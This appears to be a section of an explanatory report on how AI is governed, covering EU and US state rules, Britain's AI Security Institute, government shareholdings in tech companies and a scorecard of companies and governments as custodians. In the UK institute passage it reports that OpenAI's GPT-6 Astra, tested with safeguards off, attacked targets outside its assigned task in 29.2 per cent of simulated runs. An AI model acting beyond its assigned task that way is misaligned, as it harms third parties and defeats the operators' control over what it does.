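The European Union has the broadest binding rules. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess serious risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide sales.

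European law has also been less stable than it looks. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed a separate set of duties, which cover "high-risk" uses of AI such as screening job applicants. Many of those duties had been due to start six days later, and companies now have until December 2027 to comply.

US states passed the country's first binding safety laws for advanced AI. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but not to hire an independent auditor. The state keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only a yearly summary, starting in 2027, so outsiders can't yet judge how well the law works. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and judges may strike some of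 them down.

Britain has no law of this kind, but its AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced testing bodies. The Conservative government set it up in 2023, under a slightly different name, and the Labour government that took office in 2024 kept it. Companies give the institute access to their models voluntarily, and it can warn people about a model but can't stop a company from selling it. It was one of several groups that tested Fable 5's safeguards before release. It also tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, with some of the safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in September that Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute published those figures more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra.

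The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents on 25 September 2026. They have not agreed on a name for the accompanying talks, which Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls an AI dialogue. A channel helps only if messages reach the right people, and Norway's 1995 notice about its research rocket failed to reach them.

| Measure | Binding? | Used so far? |
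|---|---|---|
| American export control letters | Yes | Yes, against Anthropic in June 2026 |
| FTC investigation | Yes, the FTC can demand documents | Under way |
| American order of June 2026 on sharing models | No | Companies have shared models before release |
| White House accord | No | Companies are hiring auditors |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | Yes | Enforceable only since August 2026 |
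| California's law | Yes | Unclear, because reports are confidential |
| New York's law | Yes, from January 2027 | Not yet |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Yes, on Fable 5 and Astra among others |
| US–China incident channel | No | Unclear |

Apart from the courts' actions, the strongest intervention on this list was made in a private letter to one company. The measures that apply equally to all companies are either voluntary or very new.

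### Owner, customer and regulator

In August 2025 the American government became Intel's largest shareholder, with almost 10 per cent of the company. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* gives the price as $8.9 billion. Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (2026) gives $11.1 billion, which includes $2.2 billion in grants that Intel had already received. The government is also Intel's customer and regulator. Part of the money came from a programme to make chips for the armed forces, and the Commerce Department, which holds the shares, decides which advanced chips American companies may export.

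The U.S. government has taken stakes in companies other than Intel. The Pentagon put $400 million into MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, becoming its largest shareholder, and guaranteed it a minimum price. At U.S. Steel, the government took a golden share that gives it a say in decisions such as closing a plant. During the financial crisis of the late 2000s, it bought into failing companies such as General Motors and later sold its shares. Intel and MP Materials weren't about to collapse, and SAN reports that the government presents its new stakes as permanent.

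The US government can also profit from exports without owning anything. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. They needed export licences to sell those chips, so the government stood to earn more by approving sales it had restricted on security grounds.

Altman's proposal would extend this to AI companies, with every large American developer putting a 5 per cent stake into a public fund. OpenAI's stake would have been worth nearly $43 billion at its valuation of $852 billion. SAN reports that none of the other companies had said whether they would take part, and that the fund would probably need an act of Congress.

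Thubron notes that critics warn of a conflict of interest, similar to the one Sanders's dividend would create. If the government held 5 per cent of OpenAI and a safety order cut the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose about $4.3 billion on paper. This is less than a thousandth of its annual spending, so the money alone might not change many decisions. The greater temptation would be to favour one company. If the government owned shares in OpenAI but not in Anthropic, a ban like the one on Fable 5 would look suspicious even if it was justified. Under Altman's plan, the government would avoid this by taking the same share of every company, but it would then profit when the whole industry grew faster.

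The size of a shareholding is a poor guide to the control it brings. In 2021 a Chinese state fund bought 1 per cent of the main domestic subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models, and gained one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The American government took a far larger share of Intel but got no board seat.

### Scores on the six tasks

The table scores companies and governments on the tasks of a good custodian, using only what has happened with AI since 2025. The scores are rough judgements.

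| Task | Companies | Governments | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last, or hand over in good order | Good so far | States good, policies poor | What happens to the models if a leading developer goes bankrupt |
| Keep control in a crisis | Untested | Untested | How either would cope with a war, a coup or a disputed succession |
| Avoid accidents | Poor | Unknown | Accidents in secret military and intelligence work |
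| Prevent theft | No confirmed theft of a leading model's weights by December 2025 | Unknown | Thefts that nobody has noticed |
| Accept correction | Mixed | Mixed | Whether auditors and evaluators can make a company stop |
| Resist capture | Mixed | Doubtful | Whether shareholdings change how officials regulate |

The companies get credit on correction for publishing their failures and pausing work, though they did so on terms they chose themselves. The American government reversed the Fable 5 ban within three weeks, and a judge struck down one of Hegseth's two designations, but the ruling took about five months and Anthropic lost military business in the meantime. Anthropic's score on capture is mixed. It refused the Pentagon's terms, but in the same month it gave up its pledge to pause, partly because it feared its competitors.

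Governments have two "unknown" entries because no government is known to have a model as advanced as the companies' best, so these entries should not be read as good marks. If a government had such a model and it broke into somebody's computers, officials could classify the incident, and the victim might never learn who was responsible.
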